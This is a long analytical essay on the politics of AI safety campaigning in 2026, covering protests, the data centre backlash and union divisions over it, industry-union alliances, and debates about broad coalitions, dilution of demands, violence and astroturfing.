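The Declaration had little visible effect on federal bills by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act and Trahan's later outline relied on audits and disclosure, whereas the Declaration would ban designing systems that can "autonomously self-improve". The Declaration did give safety groups public support for that ban from organisations that had never endorsed it before. That support would turn into lobbying only if the teachers' union or the evangelicals used some of their influence on the issue.

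### The marches in London and San Francisco

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together in London on 28 February 2026, two months before most of the polls and elections that would make AI a mass political issue. Pull the Plug, a new group, was concerned mainly with AI's present harms, whereas PauseAI UK wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Turnout was in the hundreds. Even so, PauseAI UK's organiser had expected the march to be the largest protest ever devoted only to AI.

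The organiser had found Pull the Plug's people sincere and easy to work with but kept the two groups' identities separate. Each group had its own sign-up page, and PauseAI UK published its own demands. The protest was closer to Seattle in 1999 than to the Declaration, since the partners shared a route and a date but did not negotiate a text. Neither had to weaken its demands, but there was no joint request for a minister to accept or refuse.

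Some people in the AI safety community objected online before the march. One feared that a conflationary alliance would backfire. Another thought the hardest task was to make people understand that companies were trying to build something more capable than any human, because audiences kept imagining a better chatbot. He thought talk of present harms would make that task harder unless it led back to the problem of control. He would have felt differently if safety groups already had a helpful and politically feasible policy that needed only more supporters. But he thought the policies that would help were radical, such as barring private individuals from owning more than eight of the specialised chips that train AI, or negotiating a pause with China, and that politicians would adopt them only if they understood the danger.

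That argument is strongest against marches that seek publicity, because a crowd carrying signs about job losses, bad chatbots and extinction gives a passer-by no clear idea of what the organisers fear most. The argument is weaker against a campaign for a particular law, since a legislator's vote counts even if she misunderstands superintelligence.

One commenter asked who was behind Pull the Plug, because its website named nobody. Another disliked its demand for binding citizens' assemblies on AI and pointed to public misconceptions about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. A defender replied that such assemblies pay a small number of delegates to hear expert evidence and study a question in depth. If that is right, an assembly could also be a good place for safety groups to explain superintelligence to people with time to listen. PauseAI UK did not have to decide whether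 to support assemblies, because it had kept its demands separate from Pull the Plug's.

The following month, Michael Trazzi, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, led Stop the AI Race, a small single-issue protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. It called on AI companies to commit to pausing if their competitors did the same. The demand was clear, and a company could have accepted it without a new law, but the protest drew largely on people already worried about advanced AI.

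The two crowds were too small, and the cities too different, for a comparison to show whether adding a second movement raises turnout. PauseAI UK's separate sign-up page makes a better test possible. The organisers could compare the names on both lists and ask marchers which group had brought them, to learn how many people came only because Pull the Plug took part and how many of those later returned for a protest about superintelligence.

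## Data centres and the division among unions

The London march drew a few hundred people from across the city. *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup* (Clark, 2026) reports that as many as 600 people have turned up to local meetings about data centres in Texas. The figure comes from Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative who also heads an industry network, speaking to executives the day after the November elections. AI safety groups can find far more potential partners at these meetings than at any protest about superintelligence, but unions are on both sides of the data centre issue.

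### Who objects, and why

Most objections to data centres are local. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) describes residents' worries about electricity, scarce water and heavy construction near small towns. People who live beside finished centres complain of a constant low hum. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* cites a poll in which majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed construction, although President Trump said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist. John Hall, who runs a research centre in Houston and has worked on environmental issues since 1983, told Texas Public Radio that he had never seen so much concern in both parties.

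In Seattle, the climate group 350 Seattle and local socialists began holding public discussions in autumn 2025, before anyone had announced a large data centre in the city. The following April, news broke that four companies wanted to build at least five. Engelfried (2026) reports in *The data center backlash that's uniting America* that Seattle then became the largest American city with a data centre moratorium. In Republican-led Indiana, at least 24 of the 92 counties have passed moratoriums and three have banned data centres.

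In August 2025, 43% of 4,000 Americans polled supported having a data centre near their home, but by the following spring only 21% did, Common Dreams reports. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) cites an ABC News poll in which 66% opposed building more centres in the United States and 72% opposed building them in their own community. Salute, which services data centres, surveyed 1,000 Americans in September and reported that 41% would support a new centre in their region and 27% would oppose it. Salute asked about a region rather than a neighbourhood, which may partly explain the difference, but it also had a commercial interest in the result.

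Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, counted more than $150 billion of projects that communities stalled or defeated in 2025. Common Dreams reports about $130 billion, across at least 75 projects, for the first four months of 2026. Those totals include projects that companies may still finish or build elsewhere.

Supporters' best argument is also local. Capriglione described a city near Austin where all homes and businesses have a combined taxable value of $1.2 billion, and one unfinished data centre will add $5 billion.

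### Pauses in New York and Texas

New York's legislature passed a bill for a statewide data centre moratorium in June 2026. In July Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, imposed a one-year pause on new hyperscale centres, the largest kind. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) found that AI advocates worried that Democrats elsewhere would follow her. By early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul's desk, and lawmakers were arguing that her pause was too weak (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

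Texas changed course faster. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the epicentre of AI development. In August 2026 he halted approvals for new data centres, and in September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue them permits until they had completed audits of their power and water demands. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he said, in a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *AI Companies and Major Unions Join Together for New Data Center Push*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit a ploy to save his job, and beat him in November. She wants a moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents, though she has said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Republicans still control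 the Texas Senate, but a majority of senators have signed their own bill on cooling, water reporting and tax breaks.

Democrats who had called for pauses also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. The Arizona Daily Star's *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk* gives a Bloomberg estimate that the results in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Pennsylvania could bring stricter scrutiny to half of the country's proposed AI data centres.

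### Whether a pause slows AI

Some AI safety advocates welcome these pauses because, unlike audits and disclosure laws, they limit computing power. If companies open fewer data centres, they can do less training, and researchers get more time to learn how to control advanced AI. Officials can enforce a building permit more easily than a rule about software, since a campus that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. People can also demand a pause without believing in superintelligence.

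Other advocates doubt that local pauses reduce total computing power. Gordon Johnson, an analyst quoted by Bloomberg, expects Texas projects that already have power and permits to continue, and those with neither to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". In Salute's survey of 500 American industry executives, 32% said they had relocated or cancelled a site in the past year. Salute's figure doesn't separate relocations from cancellations, and only cancellations reduce the total.

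The effect of a pause in Texas would depend partly on how many projects moved to other states. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the new American capacity that companies plan to open in 2028, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. As a rough calculation, suppose that total capacity doubles that year, so that new centres supply half of it by December, and a pause holds back a third of the Texan share. If half of the delayed projects move to other states, the country loses 5% of its new capacity, or 2.5% of the total. With capacity doubling every year, companies would make up that loss in about two weeks. If none of the projects move, they would need about four weeks. The national halt that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez propose would delay companies far longer, although they could still build abroad.

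A company short of chips might also choose to serve fewer customers and keep training its next model, in which case the pause would achieve little of what safety advocates want.

The conditions for ending the pauses also matter. Abbott's order requires data centres to pay for their own electrical infrastructure, leave communities the water they need and keep a set distance from them. A company that met these conditions could train any model it liked. The AI Now Institute's model text for a federal moratorium adds a clause against overriding state, tribal and local reviews. This would protect communities' power to refuse data centres but would still not limit what companies train.

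### How much water data centres use

Safety advocates also worry about joining a campaign whose claims may be wrong. Many AI safety organisations grew out of the effective altruism movement, and Andy Masley, a writer in that movement, argued in 2025 that complaints about AI's water use were badly exaggerated. Capriglione made a similar point to the executives, calling the water complaints one of several "half-truths" that the industry had been too slow to answer.

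The Nation writes that large data centres can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as roughly 61,000 Americans use at home, at 82 gallons each. Few centres use nearly that much. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that all American data centres together had directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million a day. Ten centres using 5 million gallons a day would have exceeded that total, and the country has over 4,000 centres.

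| Water used | Gallons a day | Equivalent in people's home use |
|---|---|---|
| One centre at the upper limit | 5 million | 61,000 |
| Average centre, if 4,000 shared the 2023 total | 12,000 | 150 |
| All American centres, direct use, 2023 | 48 million | 580,000 |
| Power plants supplying them, 2023 | 580 million | 7 million |

These figures are weak evidence that AI is draining the country's water, since 580,000 people are less than 0.2% of the population, but they are better evidence for some local complaints. A centre that uses 1 million gallons a day takes as much as the homes of 12,000 people, a noticeable amount for a small town in a drought. The 2023 estimate predates much of the recent construction, and the laboratory expected hyperscale centres alone to consume between 16 and 33 billion gallons in 2028.

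Better figures are hard to get, partly because many companies don't report them. When Texas asked data centres and cryptocurrency miners to report their water use voluntarily, only about 20% did. Capriglione admitted that this made people suspect the industry was hiding something, and now wants an enforceable code on water, noise and lighting.

Electricity gives opponents a stronger national argument than water does. The Nation cites projections that data centres will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of American electricity by 2030, and most of the water use in the table comes from generating power. A safety group that joins a local campaign could limit its claims to electricity and measured local water use. It would also need to consider that companies can cool many centres with recycled water, which takes more electricity but would remove the complaint about water without reducing computing power.

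### The American Infrastructure Alliance

On 28 September 2026, Axios reported that AI companies, investors and unions had formed the American Infrastructure Alliance to make the case for data centres. The companies include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data-centre operator that Blackstone owns. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists five unions: the electricians (IBEW), the plumbers and pipefitters (UA), the ironworkers, the sheet-metal workers and the insulators. The alliance planned to start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

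The alliance proposes rules that state and local officials could adopt instead of moratoriums. Large users would pay for their own electricity, and companies would make enforceable commitments on costs, water and community benefits. Kenneth Cooper, the IBEW's president, said that blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs".

The alliance paid for its own poll in Indiana in August. Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* reports that 19% of residents supported building more data centres and nearly three-quarters opposed it. Support rose to 44%, still less than half, once pollsters described the alliance's proposed rules. The question also appears to have presented the rules as already in place, whereas in practice residents would hear from opponents who doubt that companies will keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute's question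 about a package of protections had the same weakness.

Even so, AI safety groups should take the result seriously. If nobody withdrew their support, about three in ten of those who hadn't supported construction came to support it once they expected lower bills and less harm to their surroundings. Those people had no objection to computing power itself. They might leave a moratorium campaign as soon as a company met their terms, just when safety advocates most wanted it to continue.

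There is little evidence so far that the alliance is changing policy. In Kokomo, Indiana, Mayor Tyler Moore announced that alliance member Digital Realty wanted to build a 476-acre campus under local rules like those the alliance proposes. But Moore had published his rules in August, before the alliance's public launch. Many residents spoke against rezoning the land, and many of the hundreds of people who commented on his Facebook post were critical.

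### What each union's members gain or lose

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a conditional ban on superintelligence, six months before several of the federation's unions joined the alliance with OpenAI, one of the companies the ban would restrain. The two commitments don't formally conflict, because the Declaration doesn't mention data centres or computing power. In practice, though, the federation has endorsed the ban while its members earn their living building data centres that companies would need to break it.

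Data centres provide construction union members with at least 40% of their work hours in the Columbus area and at least half in the IBEW's Washington branch, according to AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026). A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. Members of other unions get none of this work but may have to use, or compete with, the AI that runs in the data centres.

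| Workers | What data centres bring them | What they fear from AI | Position on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction unions | Work hours, apprenticeships, record membership | Little immediate threat | Opposed; the IBEW asked members to lobby against it |
| National Nurses United | No direct work | Unsafe staffing, surveillance, software replacing clinical judgement | Endorsed the Sanders bill |
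| Flight attendants | No direct work | Monitoring and displacement by employers | President favours slowing down; union hasn't endorsed the bill |
| Nevada Teamsters | Construction work for some members | Loss of call-centre, taxi and valet jobs for others | Unlikely to back candidates who want an outright ban |

Most of the positions in the table come from Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The American Federation of Teachers, which also signed the Declaration, declined to support a moratorium. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said the union was deferring to the AFL-CIO. At its June convention, the AFL-CIO resolved that companies should build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. The nurses could accept those terms as better than nothing, but Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, said the resolution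 fell short.

The Nevada Teamsters have the same dispute within their union. Their 30,000 members include people who build data centres near Reno and people whose jobs are disappearing in Las Vegas, where MGM Resorts laid off about 200 call-centre workers last year. CNA's *Nevada unions, politicians caught between AI job creation and destruction* reports that the union interviewed more than 180 candidates and endorsed a Democrat for governor who wanted to end new tax breaks and protect jobs but not ban construction. In Kansas, a Democratic candidate's call for a moratorium led the state's largest transit and railroad union to back a Republican for governor for the first time in more than 50 years.

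Like LIUNA, which left the BlueGreen Alliance over the Keystone XL pipeline, the construction unions chose jobs over their allies' demands. But they had made no bargain with opponents of data centres, so they were not accepting the kind of side deal that breaks an existing alliance. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, sees another difference from earlier climate disputes, because this time "the actual technology is the threat" to union jobs.

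Mark McManus, the plumbers' union president, told AP that companies would build the centres with or without his members. He is probably right about most individual projects, since only about a third of commercial construction uses union labour. His argument is weaker for legislation. Unions helped oppose a moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and stricter standards in Illinois. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that Cathy Kipp, a Colorado state senator, said her 2026 bill "was never going to get through without labor support", and that it failed even after she added tax incentives to win unions over.

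Stephen Lerner, who organised the Justice for Janitors campaign, thinks construction unions are also misjudging their own interests. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he points out that 80% of American construction workers were in unions at the end of the Second World War, compared with 11% now. He argues that when a limited number of union members move to the best-paid large projects, non-union firms take over ordinary building work, leaving the members less to return to after the boom. He says this happened during the construction of Washington's Metro. Construction unions could answer that their membership reached a record in 2025, but Lerner is warning about what happens once the companies stop building.

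### Preparing for the 2027 sessions

Unions and opponents of data centres will return to state legislatures in January. In Colorado, where at least 18 cities and towns have passed moratoriums, Representative Junie Joseph is drafting a bill to halt hyperscale centres until the state adopts rules on water and energy. Governor-elect Phil Weiser also wants rules but is open to tax incentives in places that are losing coal plants, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). Those incentives could attract construction unions, though Kipp doubts legislators will want to subsidise such unpopular buildings.

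In New Mexico, colleagues told Representative Micaela Lara Cadena in July that her proposed moratorium was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day. Nathan Small, who chairs the House budget committee and had backed a large campus for Oracle and OpenAI, also supported a pause. Lara Cadena accused House leaders who had supported the campus of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". If she is right, this is movement capture by politicians who joined late. Small said he was responding to constituents' worries about electricity prices and water. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes proposals for a pause of perhaps 18 months, a requirement that centres pay for their own energy, and an outright ban. The pause and the energy requirement together would come close to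 what the American Infrastructure Alliance is offering in other states, with a delay added.

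## The dispute among AI safety advocates over how broad to be

Campaigns against data centres could bring AI safety groups far more supporters than protests about superintelligence do, but safety advocates disagree about whether to seek those supporters. Nearly everyone in this dispute wants governments to make advanced AI safer. They differ over how many other causes a small movement can take on before it stops being about AI safety.

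### Four approaches

Anton Leicht, who credited Steve Bannon's side with defeating the moratorium on state AI laws, doesn't want a popular AI safety movement. In September 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argued that most people who want AI regulated are thinking of jobs, the environment or their dislike of technology companies. A mass movement would therefore have to appeal to those concerns and would end up serving them. He prefers small organisations that each speak for one group on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth group that campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material, and he thinks other groups could do the same for workers or artists. In his view, safety experts would still have allies in particular fights, and a scandal in one group would do less harm to the rest.

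Alex McCoy and John Sherman want to build a movement from those other concerns. McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner, was leading the left-wing half of a new group called Humans First when he spoke to Transformer in spring 2026. He said the protests that matter would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these symptoms of the unchecked power of a few investors and executives, which safety advocates also want to curb. Sherman, a television producer who now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination," though he still cares most about extinction.

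Under Felix De Simone's rule, anyone who supports the policies PauseAI US wants governments to adopt may join the group, so a worker afraid for her job and a researcher afraid of extinction can campaign together for a pause on AGI. Someone who only wants to stop AI art has little reason to join, because a pause on the most advanced systems would leave today's image generators running.

*Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter about keeping other subjects out. Some people had suggested opposing AI art and robotic weapons too, to give the public a simpler, anti-AI message. *Keep the Coalition Large* answers that opponents of superintelligence disagree about art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools, and that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity". Supporters can work on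 those issues separately. It compares this with the Cold War, when each side considered the other a terrible threat but still agreed to a direct line between Washington and Moscow. That is a better precedent for a treaty than for a domestic coalition, because both governments already feared nuclear war, whereas many parents and union members are not yet convinced that superintelligence is possible.

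| Approach | Who can take part | What they must agree on | What they campaign on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Separate groups, each with its own members | One narrow law at a time | Each group's own issue |
| McCoy and Sherman | Anyone worried about what AI companies are doing | More public control over the companies | Jobs, children and data centres as a way to reach extinction risk |
| PauseAI US | Anyone, whatever their reasons | A pause on AGI | The pause |
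| *If Anyone Builds It* site | Anyone, whatever their politics | A ban on superintelligence | Only the ban |

All these people recommend roughly what they already do. Leicht writes for policy experts, McCoy and Sherman are campaigners, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book about superintelligence to promote. Their arguments help identify what could go wrong but are weak evidence about which approach works.

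McCoy and Sherman's Effective Altruism Forum article, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, has the best evidence on recruitment. It describes a randomised study of 3,467 British adults who read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Messages about extinction also came last in the Seismic Foundation's test in the United States. The article also compares the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest.

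None of this shows that Sherman's strategy works. It depends on people who join over data centres or chatbots going on to support limits on advanced AI. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that they will, because activists who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may lose interest in larger questions about AI. Organisers could find out by asking their recruits again a year later.

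### Losing the central demand

Critics of broad alliances worry most that the alliance will survive but give less and less attention to advanced AI. Their main example is the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction until Congress passes laws to make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* complained that the bill doesn't define "safe" or "effective", and described safety advocates as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential", but about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Leicht argues that because environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more voters, they will get their way when priorities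 conflict.

Safety advocates did get at least one clause into the bill. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to one of Leicht's later essays, quoted a clause that would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against "existential risks". But the bill had almost no chance of passing, so nobody had to decide which clauses to give up, and it is a poor test of whether safety demands survive bargaining.

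How much dilution matters depends on what safety groups could win alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 2% chance of passing a law that limits advanced AI. A broad alliance has a 20% chance of passing a larger bill, but the limit stays in the final text only one time in four. The alliance then has a 5% chance of getting the limit into law, and a 15% chance that Congress passes the bill without it and considers the problem solved. If passing the bill without the limit ruled out a later one, but passing nothing left room for another attempt, the alliance would be the better choice only if that later attempt had less than about a 17% chance of success. People who expect superintelligence soon should put that chance low, so on these assumptions they have the strongest reason to risk dilution.

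Humans First quickly moved away from its founders' plan. Staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, incorporated it in January 2026 and launched it in March as a nonpartisan group, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. McCoy led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, led its right wing. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a March meeting in a Manhattan church where nearly 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, discussed the concentration of power in AI.

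A month after that meeting, Humans First became a conservative organisation with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint version had been "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right used different words and worked in different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme who had helped conceive the group, left because he didn't want it to take a side. McCoy also left, while the left wing was becoming a separate organisation.

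Humans First kept some focus on AI safety. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Few of them would have responded to an appeal from CAIS. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that in June the group announced a national day of protest against data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". But at the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, the people who talked to Transformer had come to stop a local data centre, and most knew Humans First only by name.

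The narrow groups that Leicht prefers are at less risk of capture because each keeps its own agenda. For the same reason, though, none of them is likely to make a limit on superintelligence its top priority. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway and that organised voters will shape it, so if safety advocates avoid politics, their concerns "will be left out".

### Demands that go out of date

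Leicht also argues that AI safety is unusually hard to turn into a movement because its demands have to change with the technology. Campaigners commit to a specific demand, and many will see any change to it as betrayal. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations, would now be defending a rule he considers unworkable. The best policy also depends on how strong Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models rather than train them.

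Other movements can measure their progress, which makes it easier to change their demands. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can measure how much the risk of extinction has fallen. AI safety campaigners might even celebrate a harmful change. If a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally, protesters might think they had won, while outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

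Leicht's critics can reply that some demands don't go out of date. A ban on superintelligence would apply whatever method a company used to build it. The Future of Life Institute repeated its October 2025 wording almost exactly in the Pro-Human AI Declaration the following March, though five months is a short test. Leicht's own example, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, partly supports the reply, because it united people with very different reasons behind one demand and won. He points out that the same people could not then move on to another cause, but a movement that only wants to ban superintelligence might not need to.

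Somebody would still have to turn the ban into thresholds and inspections and revise them every year or so, but a movement could leave that to specialists. Cathy Rogers of the protest research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate campaigners cooperate in a similar way, using very different tactics but agreeing on the aim of slowing and reversing warming. She wasn't sure that AI groups could settle on a single aim, and suggested that they start by meeting regularly. Supporters would also have to trust the specialists enough to accept new rules that looked like retreats.

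### Reputation and violence

Leicht thinks AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's existing support for regulation, and that a badly run movement would damage both. Few people outside the field know much about it, so the most visible protest could determine what they think of it. He cites the harm to AI safety from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist who went to prison for fraud.

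Events since then don't suggest that protests have reduced experts' influence. Activists marched and went on hunger strike, yet by July 2026 some of the most senior researchers in the industry were publicly asking for ways to slow AI down. Protests may have put off other people, including Republican officials, but those officials were already suspicious. Leicht himself reported in 2025 that the Trump administration was watching who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice it could trace to the field's major donors.

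Experts had also been damaging their own reputation. A survey of 17 prominent people in AI safety, two years before Transformer's report, found that their most common complaints about the field included overly theoretical arguments and insularity. More private meetings would not solve the problem described by one of them, the researcher Richard Ngo, who said outsiders found it hard to trust the field's stated motives when its behaviour looked so much like power-seeking.

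Violence is a more serious danger. After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk, and police reportedly found a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Late in 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that its security staff and the authorities linked to a member of another group, Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but neither group can control everyone who reads its website or joins its online forum.

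A leader's public remarks can make a broad coalition harder to maintain. A little over two weeks after hiring Sherman to run its public engagement, CAIS parted with him over recordings in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. A church or union that had joined a campaign with him would have had to explain the remark to its own members.

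Transformer argues that a broad movement would make violence less likely, because it would give angry people something useful to do. The climate movement has warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking comparable attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, but the suspect in the Altman case already had access to a peaceful group and used its forum. The people who cheered the attack online seemed to come mostly from outside AI safety, and many were simply hostile to rich executives. A larger movement would therefore offer more people a peaceful outlet but also admit more people who think such attacks are deserved. Unions and churches have an advantage here because their officers can discipline members. The radical flank studies suggest that moderates can benefit from a more extreme group if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubts that the public could do so in this case, partly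 because opponents would point to the groups' shared donors.

### Distrust of effective altruism

Many of those donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as roughly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". Most people outside those circles have no opinion of them. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, said the usual reaction was "Who are you guys?"

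Safety groups have responded partly by distancing themselves from effective altruism. During the row over Humans First, CAIS wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", although the movement's largest foundation had given CAIS millions of dollars. Sherman suggests recruiting "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. That could work well if these people speak for themselves, but if a safety group pays them and chooses their message, critics will call it astroturfing, or presenting funded and organised advocacy as spontaneous public feeling.

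### Money and the charge of astroturfing

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, claimed in Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had built Humans First because conservatives distrusted them and they needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the article in a post that got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with the companies that safety groups want to regulate, called it "troubling".

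Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave the safety group CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The foundation's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has also invested in Anthropic. CAIS then lent start-up money to Humans First, a conservative campaign it had set up. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large it was. Humans First did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on both groups and disclosed the funding in its article.

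Kremer told the Washington Examiner, "We have not taken any money from him", referring to Moskovitz, and said he had not given to CAIS for several years. Her statement may be accurate, but it doesn't rule out indirect support, since an organisation that has received millions from a donor can more easily afford to lend to others.

New campaign groups usually need start-up money, so a loan doesn't make Humans First a fake. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, confirmed the loan and CAIS's role to NBC News. Allen had been using the phrase "Humans First" to describe his own beliefs since at least May 2025, and he and Kremer both had long records as conservative activists. Residents of Kenilworth were already protesting at council meetings before Humans First held its day of protest. The fair criticism is that the group has not disclosed how much it borrowed or who else funds it.

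Some of the other accusations are weaker. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relays a Fox News review that found small crowds at five of the July protests and a branch of the Illinois Green Party among the organisers of another. Small crowds suggest that Humans First is smaller than it claims, but they don't show that anyone paid the protesters. The Green Party's opposition to data centres is also unsurprising. One Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs showed AI-generated protesters. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the local opposition, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reports that Fox News apologised on air for a similar claim by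 the investor Kevin O'Leary, saying there was "no evidence" for it.

Leicht explains why even a partly unfair accusation can do damage. If 5,000 people join a campaign against AI, a politician is interested in them mainly as a sample of a much larger group who feel the same, rather than for their votes. Once she learns that a foundation helped to assemble them, she can infer less from them about everyone else. Some organisers answer that voters count no matter who persuaded them, which is true but doesn't make the 5,000 a more reliable sample. The better answer is that independent polls and the November elections have since shown widespread worry about AI, so legislators depend less on activists to learn what the public thinks than they did when Leicht was writing.

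The industry's own campaigns are open to the same charge. Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the pro-industry network Leading the Future, had about $50 million when it announced a campaign for data centres in August, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) calls it a "dark money" group, meaning it doesn't have to name its donors. The campaign promised "grassroots engagement", and the group had already spent more than half a million dollars acquiring a list of followers. This makes the industry's complaints about Humans First look selective, but a union or a church should still ask who is paying for any campaign before joining it.

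The Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" advertisements are a more open way to spend money. They focus on work and families, and the launch, announced in Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026), featured Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The institute worries most about superintelligence, so it is using Sherman's method of starting from nearer concerns. But it campaigns under its own name, and anyone can look up its aims.

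Donors could also fund partner organisations directly. One organiser has urged safety donors to support groups of voice actors, technology workers and Christians without conditions, because the groups' leaders already distrust advocates with ties to technology companies. In his view, a single grant that seemed to buy influence would confirm their suspicions. But unconditional grants would leave partners free to ignore superintelligence, so a donor who cares mainly about extinction would have to accept that some of the money would do nothing to prevent it.

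### Whether AI companies belong in the alliance

Partners are likely to be most suspicious when the money comes from an AI company. Some child-safety organisations left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realised OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer. Common Sense Media, which has defended state AI laws alongside Encode, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children's AI safety. Anthropic gave $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, said it had raised by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

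AI safety researchers and AI companies are much closer to each other than environmentalists are to oil companies. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* attributes this to a shared belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI act on human values. Among environmentalists, only those who want to make fossil fuels cleaner, for example by capturing carbon from power stations, accept the oil industry's basic aim. Others want less economic activity, or plentiful energy from sources such as solar or nuclear power.

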